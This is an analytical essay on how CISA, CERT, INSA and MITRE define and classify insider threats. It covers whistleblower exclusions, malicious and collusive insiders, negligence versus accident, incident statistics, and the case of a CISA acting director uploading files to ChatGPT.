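Section 7(e) of Executive Order 13587 excludes lawful whistleblowing from the programmes. The bodies the order creates and the activities it directs "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures by government employees or contractors that are lawful under, and protected by, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, the Inspector General Act of 1978 or similar rules.

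The exclusion depends on whether the disclosure is legal, regardless of motive. An analyst who gives her agency's inspector general classified documents showing unlawful surveillance, through the proper channel, is protected. If she gives the same documents to a newspaper for the same reason, she generally is not, because these laws do not usually protect the publication of classified material.

Section 7(e) restricts what programmes may do but does not change the definition of the threat, and it should mainly affect monitoring. Agencies have to monitor activity on classified networks, and software that flags large downloads will flag an analyst gathering evidence for an inspector general as well as one gathering documents for a foreign government. The words "seek to" appear to allow this, since they bar a programme from looking for whistleblowers but not from coming across them. But officials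 may have to investigate a download before they can tell that they should leave it alone.

The accompanying standards offer some protection by requiring each agency's senior official to consult its lawyers and civil liberties officials so that the programme respects whistleblower protections. But by its own terms the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an analyst whose agency ignored section 7(e) would have to rely on the whistleblower laws themselves.

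None of the definitions from CERT, INSA, CISA or NPSA contains a similar exclusion. The gap is clearest in INSA's, which covers acts that contravene "law or policy". An employee who reports a safety violation to a regulator may breach the company's confidentiality policy while the law protects the report. If the company counts the report as a loss of information, the employee meets INSA's definition. A private employer that adopts this wording would do well to add its own exclusion.

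### How broad the term should be

The definition on CISA's page is broad. It covers offensive jokes as well as physical attacks under workplace violence, and it includes "indirect" third-party threats, which are flaws in systems, not acts of people. An unpatched server at a payroll supplier does not use authorised access and has no state of mind, so most columns in the table above would be blank for it. Security specialists would ordinarily call it a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that somebody could exploit, and the hospital or the bank could not fix it by vetting or training its own staff.

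Critics at SANS, which trains security professionals, and at West Point, the US military academy, object that a term covering everything gives no guidance. An offensive joke is a matter for a manager or the personnel department, a misdirected email calls for training or a warning before the message is sent, and the sale of source code calls for investigators and lawyers. Someone told only that there has been "an insider incident" does not know which of these to arrange.

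Some supporters of a broad definition use arguments that also support its critics. Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust, quoted alongside other vendors in *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), argues that nearly every successful attack eventually uses a trusted identity, so the attack path "almost always becomes an insider problem". He offers this as a reason to take insiders seriously, but if he is right, calling an attack an insider problem barely distinguishes it from any other attack.

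Broad definitions also make the statistics harder to interpret. Security Today reports that CISA cites research in which the average annual cost of insider incidents rose from $16.2 million to $17.4 million between 2023 and 2024. A total that includes both mistakes and theft could rise because of more espionage, more misdirected emails or more expensive repairs, and each would justify different spending. Mika Aalto of the training company Hoxhunt told Alger that he does not expect malicious activity ever to overtake negligence. If he is right, most incidents in any broad count will be careless ones, and a large change in the number of malicious incidents may barely affect the total. If a company has 95 careless incidents and 5 cases of sabotage in one year, and 95 and 10 in the next, sabotage has doubled but the total has risen by only 5%.

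The best argument for a broad definition is that the same controls often work against both kinds of harm. A limit on how many records one account can export would have stopped both Daniel and Ruth, without the hospital needing to know what either intended. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists the features of an effective programme in CISA's guide, including controlling and tracking access to limit harm from both deliberate and accidental actions. Aviv Nahum of Above Security told Alger that an insider may be coerced, or may not know they are helping an attacker, and that all these cases involve trusted access that creates risk. This supports broad controls, but it gives little reason to report all the results under one label.

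CISA answers its critics by saying that the right definition depends on context and that each organisation should tailor its own. It offers bodies outside DHS a general definition that they may find "better suited and adaptable". The National Insider Threat Task Force reasoned similarly about programme standards. Because its agencies had different systems and missions, it concluded that new requirements for all of them would produce a "one-size-fits-some solution".

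Tailoring the term works well enough inside one organisation. A bank, for example, can concentrate on fraud and leave offensive jokes to its personnel department. But two companies that have each tailored the term can no longer compare their incident counts. Tailoring also fits poorly with NPSA's reason for having definitions, which is to allow everyone to "be on the same page". An organisation can get most of the benefit of both approaches if it uses a broad definition to decide where controls are needed, and then records the act, the insider's state of mind and the victim of each incident separately.

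### CISA's revision of September 2026

The CISA definitions quoted above come from its web page as of September 2025, a year before the agency revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide. News coverage of the revision does not mention a new definition, and what it describes fits the old one. MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource* reports that in January CISA still referred to insider threats "driven by intent or accident". Infosecurity Magazine notes that the revised guide covers preventing violence and saving lives as well as data loss, and that it is part of the agency's work on physical security. The scope therefore seems as wide as before, although the exact wording may have changed.

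Press reports differ on what the guide's new material says about artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine and SecureWorld both describe the material as limited to AI that people use to manipulate or deceive. Security Today gives a longer list, in which insiders with privileged access might poison training data, alter a model's parameters or expose sensitive information through AI tools that their employer has not approved. The longer list is more likely to be right, because its examples are specific enough to suggest that they come from the guide itself, while the narrower description closely matches the summary in CISA's announcement. In both accounts, the insider is a person. An engineer who poisoned training data would have met CISA's general definition before the revision too, because he would have used his access to damage the integrity of the organisation's data.

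## Malicious insiders

A malicious insider intends to harm the organisation or to gain at its expense. Classification schemes sort these insiders mainly by the harm they do or by their motive. CERT and INSA use types of harm, such as sabotage or fraud, while other schemes use motives, such as money, revenge or political belief. An employer that discovers an incident can usually identify the harm, but it may never establish the motive.

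The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) requires only that a malicious insider intentionally exceeded or used their access in a way that hurt the organisation's information, systems or workforce. This definition puts little weight on motive. "Intentionally" applies to the use of access, not to the harm, so the definition, read literally, includes people who knowingly break a rule without malice.

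### Types by harm

By 2018 CERT had collected more than 1,500 cases. The CERT National Insider Threat Center sorted 1,154 malicious ones into four classes, the first three of which can overlap:

- IT sabotage: using information technology to direct specific harm at an organisation or an individual
- theft of intellectual property: using information technology to steal it, including industrial espionage that involves outsiders
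- fraud: changing, adding or deleting an organisation's data for personal gain, or stealing information that leads to an identity crime
- miscellaneous: everything else, which came to 65 cases

These figures leave out workplace violence and espionage. The next edition of the guide (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) lists both as separate types, along with misuse of authorised access.

INSA reviewed more than 35 types of insider threat for its *Categories of Insider Threats* because organisations were all using their own terms. Its malicious types are sabotage, fraud, workplace violence and theft of intellectual property or national defence information. The theft category includes espionage. An analyst who gives classified plans to a foreign government therefore commits theft in INSA's scheme but espionage in CERT's. Both schemes count it as theft when an engineer gives that government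 a company's trade secrets.

Both CERT schemes sort cases by purpose as well as harm. The 2009 categories included "theft or modification for financial gain" and "theft for business advantage". In 2012 CERT replaced these with fraud and theft of intellectual property, but kept personal gain in the definition of fraud. A benefits clerk who alters records so that strangers in need receive more money gains nothing herself, so CERT would probably have to classify her case as "miscellaneous".

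The category of intellectual property theft is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on motive. Osterritter's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) describes a document-imaging firm that a technology company had hired to copy trade secrets for a lawsuit. Someone at the firm informally took on a relative to help with the heavy workload. The relative stole the secrets and posted them, at a cost of about $25 million. Osterritter gives no reason for the theft, but the case is still easy to classify by the harm it caused.

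### Actors, timing and methods

Sorting by harm is useful mainly because the types differ in who commits them and when. In CERT's profiles, as summarised in *Insight into Insiders and IT*, saboteurs are usually disgruntled employees with technical backgrounds and administrator's privileges. A typical case involves a logic bomb, code that lies dormant until a set date or event, which goes off after the employee has left. According to CERT's *Chapter 2. Insider IT Sabotage*, sabotage cases include the most technically sophisticated attacks in its database. In one sabotage case, a former system administrator permanently destroyed 18 months of cancer research.

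The most common methods of sabotage are simpler than planting malicious code. Gardner and colleagues counted 135 incidents in which insiders modified critical data, 91 in which they deleted it, and 42 in which they planted malicious code. Security staff who search a departing administrator's files for logic bombs would miss most of these incidents.

People who steal intellectual property include clerks and salespeople as well as engineers and developers. They often take material they work with every day, and they do so when they leave their jobs. Osterritter gives the example of a computer engineer who went on medical leave, claiming to have tuberculosis and meningitis. During the leave, the engineer downloaded company documents from abroad and accepted a job with a foreign firm. After returning to work, the engineer downloaded more than 200 technical documents unrelated to the job, carried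 two large bags of material out of the building and resigned the next day. A random search at an airport stopped the engineer just before boarding a flight with trade secrets worth $600 million.

Fraud follows a different timeline, because the insider usually wants to keep the job. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 67 cases of insider fraud, mostly in US banking and finance, and 13 frauds by outsiders. On average, the insiders had worked for their employers for more than five years before they began, and the employers took almost 32 months to notice. Few of the insiders held technical jobs. Audits exposed 41% of the frauds, while fraud-detection software was known to have helped expose only 6%.

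The typical fraudster is harder to describe. CERT generally describes a junior, non-technical employee, such as a help desk worker, who is greedy or short of money. But in about half of the cases that Cummings and colleagues modelled, the fraudster was a manager who could alter business processes, sometimes by manipulating subordinates. Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average and cost about $200,000, compared with 18 months and $112,000 for other staff. Accountants, whom the study counted as non-managers, caused greater losses than either group's average, at about $472,000.

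These differences affect which controls work. A check on what people download in their last month at work might catch an engineer leaving for a competitor, but would do little about an accountant who intends to stay for another ten years. Across all types of incident, Gardner and colleagues found that the most common sources of stress were dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245), far ahead of financial problems (33). Part of that gap may reflect what gets recorded, since employers always know when someone has left but often don't know about their debts.

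CERT has studied spies and violent employees separately. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) uses models to compare the two. The CERT National Insider Threat Center describes a model of the path towards a violent attack, which includes warning signs of both violence and suicide because the two often overlap. By 2018, CERT had only begun to add violent incidents to its collection, and the 1,154 malicious cases include none.

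### Convicted insiders as a sample

How common each type appears to be depends heavily on which cases researchers collected. *Insight into Insiders and IT* reports the breakdown by type for three collections. CERT and the Secret Service compiled the first two, and CERT researchers described the third in a book.

| Collection | Cases | Fraud | IT sabotage | Theft of intellectual property | Two types at once | Miscellaneous |
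|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sector, 1996–2002 | 23 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Government, 1996–2002 | 36 | 21 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Book, 2012 | 51 | 12 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Fraud alone accounts for about two-thirds of the financial cases and less than a quarter of those in the book. In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) drew 54 sabotage cases from another early sample of 150 insider crimes, a share that falls between those in the other two samples. None of these proportions is a good estimate of how common each type is in the economy as a whole.

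A more serious problem is that nearly all the insiders in CERT's collection were caught. According to CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, a US court had found the insider guilty in each of the more than 700 cases. The later collection of over 3,000 also includes people found liable in civil actions. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) acknowledges that such a sample is limited, since employers had detected all the incidents and most had led to legal action.

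The sample therefore leaves out anyone who escaped notice and most people whose employers quietly dismissed them. It probably also overrepresents motives that are easy to prove. Prosecutors can trace a payment through a bank account, but someone who acted out of belief may leave no such evidence.

*Insight into Insiders and IT* summarises a 2005 scheme by Cole and Ring, which contrasts "low-end" insiders, who get caught, with "high-end" ones, most of whom do not. Cole and Ring describe high-end insiders as diligent, trusted and quick to win promotion, which is also true of many excellent employees. The description is plausible, but it is hard to see how anyone could check it, since most of the insiders it covers are absent from the records.

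Independent researchers have not been able to fill the gap. In *An Empirical Validation of Malicious Insider Characteristics*, Liang, Biros and Luse say that empirical work on malicious insiders is rare because data are lacking. They analysed 133 cases from military units, intelligence agencies and businesses, a large sample for the field, but they too had to rely on publicly documented cases.

### Types by motive

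Cole and Ring name three recurring motives: financial, political and personal. A political motive might be an employee's strong objection to what the employer does. By "personal" they mean mainly blackmail, in which a recruiter finds a damaging secret in someone's past or sets a trap to create one. Hayden's 1999 scheme, also summarised in *Insight into Insiders and IT*, separates the traitor, who wants to damage or sell out the organisation, from the zealot, who believes it is on the wrong side of an issue and tries to correct it.

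Shaw and Fischer (2005) divide malicious insiders into narrower types. "Avengers" act on impulse over a perceived injustice. "Proprietors" feel that they own the systems they run and would rather destroy them than hand them over. "Machiavellians" advance their careers by doing damage, for instance by planting a serious bug so that they can take credit for finding it. "Moles" take the job to steal for a foreign country or a competitor.

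Such distinctions can help an employer prevent harm. An avenger and a proprietor might both delete a database, but a fair hearing might have calmed the avenger, whereas the proprietor should have shared control of the system equally with a colleague from the start. However, people often have more than one motive. An administrator who has run a system alone for ten years and then loses a promotion could be both a proprietor and an avenger.

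CISA includes motive in its definition of intentional threats, which it describes as acts to harm an organisation "for personal benefit or to act on a personal grievance". It notes that people often call the intentional insider a "malicious insider". Its main example is someone who wants to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal.

Such grievances seem less common in CERT's data than the example suggests. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), only 51 insiders, or 4.6%, showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of them committed IT sabotage. The true share could be higher, because prosecutors who can prove a theft have little need to show that the thief was disgruntled.

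### Conviction, coercion and conscience

CISA's two motives, personal benefit and personal grievance, leave out some people who plainly act on purpose. Suppose that Helen, an analyst at a defence ministry, passes missile designs to a foreign government because she believes a balance of power will prevent a war. She takes no money, and she likes her job. Easing her conscience could count as a personal benefit, but only in a sense that covers every deliberate act. She has no personal grievance either, unless a political disagreement counts as one.

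CISA almost certainly didn't intend to exclude Helen. The same page lists espionage and terrorism as forms of insider threat, and it describes the goal of terrorism as promoting "a political or social objective". The simplest fix would be to remove the motives from the definition and record them separately. Hayden's zealot category and Cole and Ring's political motive both fit her.

Suppose officers of a foreign intelligence service tell Viktor, an engineer, that they will imprison his parents unless he copies a set of designs. He has no grievance against his employer and does not want to harm it. His parents' safety is a benefit of a kind, but calling it "personal benefit" would put him in the same group as someone who sells the designs to get rich.

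Viktor does not fit most definitions of a malicious insider, including the one at the start of this section, because he neither means to harm the company nor gains at its expense. He does meet the CERT National Insider Threat Center's definition, which requires only that an insider used their access intentionally and that harm followed. Cole and Ring's "personal" motive comes closest to describing him, though their examples involve a victim's own secrets rather than threats to relatives.

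Viktor is better described as an intentional but not malicious insider. The distinction matters most before he has copied anything. Checks for debt or resentment would probably not identify him, and his employer's best chance of learning about the threat is for him to report it. He is less likely to do so if he expects the company to treat him as a traitor.

A whistleblower is harder still to classify. Maria, an engineer at a car manufacturer, has signed a secrecy agreement. She discovers that the company has falsified crash tests and gives the results to a journalist. If she does it solely to protect drivers, she has neither of the motives in CISA's definition. If she does it partly because her manager humiliated her, she has a personal grievance and may meet the definition, although the documents, the breach and the public benefit are the same.

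*Insight into Insiders and IT* places whistleblowers among malicious insiders. The survey accepts that they usually act out of loyalty to their society or country, while breaking an official secrets act or a promise of confidentiality. It takes no side on whether they are right, and follows existing taxonomies "purely for incident classification purposes". This makes some sense, because its scheme has only two main branches, malicious and unintentional, and Maria's disclosure was deliberate. Her reasons may not matter to a researcher designing software to detect unusual downloads.

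The objection is that "malicious" is a claim about a person's motives, and in this case it contradicts the survey's own account of those motives. If a company adopts the scheme, Maria's personnel file may describe her as a malicious insider without the paper's disclaimer, and the annual figures may count her with people who sold customer records. US federal programmes must exclude lawful whistleblowing, but a private company's scheme may have no such exclusion.

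The objection seems right. Renaming the branch "intentional" would remove the accusation and keep everything useful for classification. A separate entry could then record that the insider disclosed apparent wrongdoing, leaving a court or regulator to decide whether the disclosure was justified.

### Collusion

CISA also defines collusive threats, in which one or more insiders work with an outsider to compromise an organisation. It notes that cybercriminals frequently recruit insiders for fraud, theft of intellectual property, espionage or a combination of these. One example is a janitor who accepts "bonus pay" from an outsider to plug in a USB drive.

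Collusion overlaps with the other types because it describes who took part, not what harm they did or why. A bank clerk who sells account details to a criminal gang has committed both fraud and collusion, and an engineer who steals designs at a competitor's request has committed both intellectual property theft and collusion. If an incident form allows only one category, some frauds involving collusion will be recorded as fraud and others as collusion, and the company will not be able to count either accurately. Collusion works better as a separate question, answered for every incident.

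CISA also makes collusive threats a subset of malicious ones. Helen worked with a foreign government, so she fits the description of collusion, but she lacks the motives that CISA requires for a malicious threat. Viktor also fits the description of collusion but lacks those motives.

The Software Engineering Institute counted who worked with whom in its malicious cases, excluding any that ended in dismissal of the case or an out-of-court settlement:

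| Who else took part | Insiders |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 683 |
| Outsiders only | 171 |
| Other insiders only | 61 |
| Both outsiders and other insiders | 67 |
| Unknown | 123 |

CISA's type would cover the 238 who worked with outsiders, but not the 61 who conspired only with colleagues. That omission matters for any control that requires two people to approve an action, because two colluding employees can defeat it without outside help. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, so at least 81 of the 238 had no recorded recruiter. Some of those may have sought a buyer themselves, and training staff only to refuse approaches from strangers would not stop them.

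Estimates of collusion vary even within one research group. The Software Engineering Institute told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2011 that almost half of malicious insiders in financial services had colluded with outsiders and that a third had recruited other insiders. A year later, Cummings and colleagues found collusion of any kind in only 16% of their fraud cases, and collusion with another insider in one case. They used a set of Secret Service cases from 2005 onwards and warn that how they selected the cases makes it hard to generalise. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often fraudsters at banks have accomplices.

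### Inferring intent

To apply any of these types, the employer must know that the insider acted on purpose. It usually has to work this out after the event, and the act itself may be little help. CISA's description of sabotage includes "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures", while its examples of negligence include ignoring messages to install security patches. If an administrator leaves a server unpatched for six months and an attacker gets in, the omission could be sabotage or negligence.

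Investigators look for evidence of intent in the circumstances around the act. In another of Osterritter's cases, an employee of a financial firm copied trading data to removable drives and a personal email account. This alone might have been a careless way to work from home, but the employee had also set up several virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one) to send data out past the firm's security controls. After the firm confronted the employee, it found that someone had tried to erase several hard drives, and the employee tried to get an accomplice to dispose of them. All of this is difficult to explain as carelessness, but most of the evidence emerged only because the firm had begun to investigate.

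An insider is therefore often labelled malicious only after an investigation, and the label depends on how far the investigation goes. Of the 67 insiders that Cummings and colleagues studied, one was never convicted. Investigators had found enough evidence to prosecute, but prosecutors declined the case for other reasons. A count limited to convictions would leave that person out. A company that settles privately with a departing engineer may never learn whether he meant to take the designs to a competitor or wanted a record of his own work. CISA counts taking one's own inventions as theft, but an engineer who sincerely believed they belonged to him may not have intended to steal.

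An employer has to respond before there is a verdict. It can suspend an account and preserve the logs without deciding what the owner intended, and it can record intent as "unknown" until there is evidence either way. If its incident form offers only "malicious" and "unintentional", whoever fills it in on the first day has to guess, and later investigators may treat that guess as a finding.

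## Negligent and accidental insiders

An insider who meant no harm may still have broken a rule on purpose, so ruling out malice isn't enough to classify an incident. CERT puts all harm without malice into one category, the unintentional insider threat. CISA divides such harm into negligence and accident, and some of the problems with its labels come from where it separates the two.

### CERT's definition

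CERT published a working definition of the unintentional insider threat in 2013. The Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) reprints it with its four numbered elements. In plain words, they are:

1. The person is an employee, contractor or business partner of the organisation, or used to be one.
2. The organisation has at some time authorised them to use its network, systems or data.
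3. They do something, or fail to do something, with no malicious intent.
4. This harms the organisation's information or information systems (through a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability), or makes serious harm in future substantially more likely.

The first two elements are close to CERT's definition of a malicious insider at the time. The third covers omissions, and it can apply to someone who knows the rules. CERT's example of harm without malice is a guard who doesn't check badges and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. The guard knows he is supposed to check, but he doesn't mean to let in an arsonist.

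The fourth element requires that the probability of serious harm has risen substantially, even if no harm has happened yet. An employee who leaves a laptop on a train probably meets this test if the disk is unencrypted, but probably doesn't if it is well encrypted and the thief has no password.

In its second report, on social engineering (deceiving people into giving away information or access), CERT extended the harm in the fourth element from information systems to the organisation's resources and assets, including financial systems. It also added "unwittingly" before "causes harm", to stress that these insiders largely do not know or understand the effect of what they do. INSA kept the narrower ending about information and information systems in its category of unintentional threats.

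The added word, "unwittingly", matters for people who know that harm will follow but do not want it. Viktor, the engineer who copied designs because foreign officers threatened his parents, had no malicious intent towards his employer, so the 2013 wording would have made him an unintentional insider threat even though he knew what he was doing. The new wording excludes him. It still covers the guard, because "unwittingly" applies to the harm and not to the breach of the rule, and he did not know who was coming through the door.

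### The cases behind it

The 2013 study combined a review of research on human error with a collection of incidents. *Unintentional Insider Threat*, by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, describes how the team took cases from public sources and CERT's database, and recorded for each the roles of the people involved, the underlying causes, the system and format of the data, and the industry. Only 35 incidents had enough information to analyse. The paper gives the share of each type, and the counts below are calculated from those shares.

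| Type of incident | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure, such as a file posted on a public website or sent to the wrong person | 49% | 17 |
| Outside entry through deception and malicious software, such as a phishing email or a planted USB drive | 17% | 6 |
| Paper records lost, stolen or thrown away | 6% | 2 |
| Portable equipment lost, stolen or thrown away | 28% | 10 |

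Most of the accidental disclosures happened through the internet or email. Greitzer and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the sample is small and probably skewed. Organisations are reluctant to report their own mistakes, so a public collection will tend to contain the ones they could not keep quiet. For example, a hospital that emails patients' records to strangers may have to tell the patients, but outsiders may never learn that it left the records in a folder too many of its staff could open.

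By July 2014 CERT's collection had grown to 110 cases, of which 44, or 40%, involved phishing or other deception. The increase from 17% a year earlier does not establish a trend, because CERT had sought out social engineering cases for its second report. It had also widened the category to include outsiders who tricked someone into revealing a password and then used it, without malicious software. Cases with malicious software numbered 23, or 21% of the collection, close to the original share.

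A more basic limit of these figures is that they do not show how many people knew they were breaking a rule, because CERT's four types describe only how the information got out. A lost laptop, for example, may belong to someone who forgot it in a taxi or to someone who had taken it home against the rules. CERT did look for causes, but the Software Engineering Institute acknowledges that incident reports seldom contain enough detail to analyse them. Khan, Houghton and Sharples took a more promising approach in *Understanding factors that influence unintentional insider threat*, drawing on the experience of people who had fallen victim to such incidents.

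### Negligence and accident in CISA's scheme

CISA distinguishes negligent from accidental insiders by what they knew. Negligent insiders usually know the security or IT rules "but choose to ignore them", while accidental insiders create a risk by mistake. Organisations cannot prevent every accident, so CISA expects them to reduce the number and limit the damage from those that still happen.

The examples do not always match these definitions. Ignoring messages to install security updates and letting a stranger follow you through a secure door both fit the definition of negligence reasonably well. But CISA also lists losing a portable storage device as negligence, although people do not usually choose to do this. It lists improper disposal of sensitive documents as an accident, although an employee who knows about the shredder but uses the wastepaper bin because it is closer has ignored a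 policy. An employer who classifies incidents by comparing them with the examples will sort them by what happened rather than by what the employee knew.

A larger problem is that CISA classifies negligence as "unintentional". Someone who holds a secure door open for a stranger, knowing the rule against it, breaks the rule intentionally, even if they intend no harm. CISA defines negligence by that choice, but its heading refers to the harm.

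CISA also lists noncompliance with IT procedures under sabotage, so an administrator's decision to skip an update can be classed as either "unintentional" or "intentional". The label depends on whether he was lazy or wanted to let an attacker in, even though he chose to skip the update in both cases.

*Our Approach*, by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, divides non-malicious insiders into three groups. Negligent insiders "do know and do not care", mistaken insiders make genuine errors, and outsmarted insiders fall for an adversary's new trick before anyone has trained them to recognise it. MITRE objects that organisations call all three groups negligent and treat them as though they were to blame. It argues that employees who are sent for remedial training or reported to a supervisor after an honest mistake may feel helpless and stop trying to be vigilant. MITRE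 bases this on its behavioural scientists' observations and gives no figures for how often it happens, but it plausibly describes how people react to unfair treatment.

Surveys tend to merge the categories that MITRE wants to separate. Security Magazine's *55% of insider threats come from a negligent or mistaken insider* groups people who ignored a rule with people who made an error, and puts outsmarted insiders, at 20%, in a separate category. The headline is also misleading, because 55% is the share of respondents who considered a negligent or mistaken insider the most likely cause of insider risk, not the share of incidents. A Ponemon Institute survey of 1,071 security practitioners in the United States and Germany also mixes the categories. HSToday's report on it lists sharing passwords, bypassing security procedures and falling for phishing together as things that careless employees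 do. Most people who share a password do so knowingly, unlike people who fall for phishing.

### Three separate questions

An employer can avoid much of this confusion by recording separately, for each incident, whether the act was deliberate, whether the person knew the rule, and whether the person wanted to cause harm.

The first question should be about the part of the act that caused the trouble, because almost every mistake involves doing something on purpose. A shorter paper based on the Software Engineering Institute's report, also titled *Unintentional Insider Threats*, describes an employee who works late on her company's quarterly forecast and tries to email the spreadsheet to her boss. The next morning, she finds a reply from a writer at the industry's largest trade magazine, thanking her for the data. The answer for her is no, because she did not mean to send the email to a journalist.

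| Example | Act deliberate? | Rule known? | Harm wanted? | Probable CISA label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator deletes the backups in revenge for his dismissal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intentional |
| A guard waves people through without checking their badges | Yes | Yes | No | Unintentional: negligence |
| A new clerk puts confidential papers in the ordinary bin, unaware that she should shred them | Yes | No | No | Unintentional: accident |
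| A tired employee emails the forecast to the wrong person | No | Yes | No | Unintentional: accident |

The guard and the administrator both broke a rule they knew, and both could have done otherwise. CISA classifies the administrator as an intentional threat and the guard as an unintentional one because only the administrator wanted to cause harm. This puts the guard in the same category as the tired employee, who would have corrected the address if she had noticed the mistake.

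CISA's scheme gives the clerk and the tired employee the same label, but they need different help. The employer should tell the clerk about the shredder. The tired employee already knows that forecasts are confidential, so repeating the rule will achieve little, and an on-screen warning before a message leaves the company would be more useful. For the guard, the employer first has to find out why he stopped checking. He may be lazy, or he may have had a queue of two hundred people at half past eight and a manager who complained about delays.

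In the grid, "harm wanted" does not distinguish a guard who never thought about intruders from one who thought about them and decided to take the chance. Criminal lawyers call the second attitude recklessness, and an employer dealing with serious hazards would want to record it.

### A nurse, an engineer and an official

Suppose a nurse's login fails during a night shift, and she must check a patient's record for allergies before giving him a drug he needs. She opens it with a password a colleague gives her. She acted deliberately and knew the rule against sharing passwords, but she meant no harm. She belongs beside the guard on the grid, and CISA's scheme would classify her as negligent.

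The usual descriptions of negligence do not fit the nurse. She was not careless, at least about the patient, and she does not match MITRE's phrase "do know and do not care". CERT's category seems more suitable, but a strict reader of its revised definition could leave her out. The hospital's records now show that her colleague opened the file, which damages their integrity, and if the nurse realised this would happen, she did not cause that harm "unwittingly". CERT surely did not add that word to exclude people like her.

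Suppose an engineer at a software company has to release a change by Friday. Company policy requires a second engineer to review it, but the only one available is away until Monday. He releases it unreviewed, and a fault in it takes the service down for six hours. Like the nurse, he acted deliberately and knew the rule, but wished no harm. Security Magazine describes this sort of negligence as knowingly working around a policy, "usually for good reason", such as a deadline, while still making a conscious decision to act inappropriately.

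Many people would judge the nurse less harshly than the engineer, even though their answers in the grid are identical. She broke the rule to help someone who might have suffered if she had waited, while the engineer could have told his manager that the release would be late. The three questions classify the act, but whether it was justified depends on the reason for it and on what else the person could have done. An employer that disciplines people according to their row in the grid would treat the nurse unfairly.

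The third case is real: the upload to ChatGPT by Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director at the time. Sakellariadis (2026) broke the story for Politico on 27 January, citing four officials of the Department of Homeland Security. The uploads, which took place the previous summer, set off several automated warnings designed to stop theft or unintentional disclosure of government material. Gottumukkala had asked the office of CISA's chief information officer for special permission to use the tool soon after he arrived. (He has since left the post, which Nick Andersen held by November, according to Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*.)

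CISA does not dispute that its acting director used ChatGPT. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*, its spokeswoman said he had permission to use it with "DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". NDTV's *Trump's Indian-Origin Cyber Chief Uploaded Critical Files On ChatGPT* adds that none of the files was classified, though some were marked "for official use only", a government label for sensitive material not meant for release. It also repeats an accusation from the Politico report that he had abused the permission.

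The uploads were presumably deliberate, and nothing in the reporting suggests that he wanted harm. The difficulty lies in the question about the rule. He certainly knew that the department blocked ChatGPT, since he asked for an exception, but the published accounts do not establish whether the exception covered documents with that marking. There are at least three possibilities:

- The exception covered the documents. He then broke no rule, and any fault lies with the decision to grant it on those terms.
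- It did not cover them, and he knew this. He would then be negligent in CISA's own terms.
- It did not cover them, but he believed that it did. This would be a mistake about the rule, and closer to the clerk with the confidential papers.

The dates are also disputed. According to NDTV, Politico's sources placed the warnings in August 2025, while CISA maintains that Gottumukkala last used the tool in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. If the exception had ended by August and the uploads came afterwards, the first possibility would be ruled out. The department held an internal review, but its conclusion was unclear when the story appeared. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February, citing reports that Gottumukkala had gone through the uploads with senior officials as part of that review (Grassley, 2026).

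The entry under "rule known" should be "unclear" until somebody publishes the terms of the exception. The case also shows that the grid assumes a rule applied to the act. An employer using the grid should first check whether anyone had waived the rule, for whom and for how long.

### Blaming the person or the organisation

All three questions are about the individual. Greitzer and colleagues argue that organisations should instead concentrate on the conditions that contributed to an error or "even made inevitable" its consequences, such as unclear procedures, too few staff, time pressure, fatigue and confusing security tools. They argue that organisations can greatly reduce human error but never eliminate it.

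The research they review gives this some support. People with heavy email loads are more likely to respond to phishing. Stress narrows attention, so people notice fewer warning signs, and time pressure worsens the performance of even well-trained staff. People under a high mental workload also tend to lower their standards and skip some steps in a security process, including critical ones, so a deliberate breach like the engineer's skipped review may be a common response to overload.

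Published studies have found that between 3% and 11% of people respond to phishing messages. At those rates, an attacker who writes to all 2,000 employees of a company will get responses from between 60 and 220 of them. The company would do better to assume that somebody will always respond, and design its systems to limit what an attacker can do next, than to call each of those employees careless.

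Employees may also be less likely to report mistakes if they expect to be blamed. The Software Engineering Institute recommends a confidential database to which organisations would report their own unintentional incidents and near misses, which are events that do little or no damage but reveal a weakness. Many hospitals and factories already collect such reports internally for safety. The employee who sent the forecast to a trade magazine told her boss at once, which gave the company a chance to contact the writer before publication. She might have kept quiet if the last person to admit such a mistake had been fired.

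One good reply to this is that the link may not be causal. The Software Engineering Institute cautions that its research has generally not shown that these conditions cause incidents, and asks readers to understand "contributing factor" as "potential contributing factor". Almost every office has tired people with too much email, so showing that workload caused the mistakes would require comparing the people who made them with equally busy colleagues who did not. A collection of incidents includes only the people who made mistakes.

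The second reply is that the argument from design works much better for errors than for choices. The engineer could have waited until Monday, as other engineers with the same deadlines presumably did, whereas nobody can decide not to mistype an address. If the company always attributes a skipped review to pressure, staff will learn that reviews are optional when they are busy. Greitzer and colleagues themselves accept that people with a high tolerance for risk may take big risks despite their training. But they warn that testing employees for such traits may conflict with American laws on disability and discrimination, and that weak indicators may not justify the intrusion.

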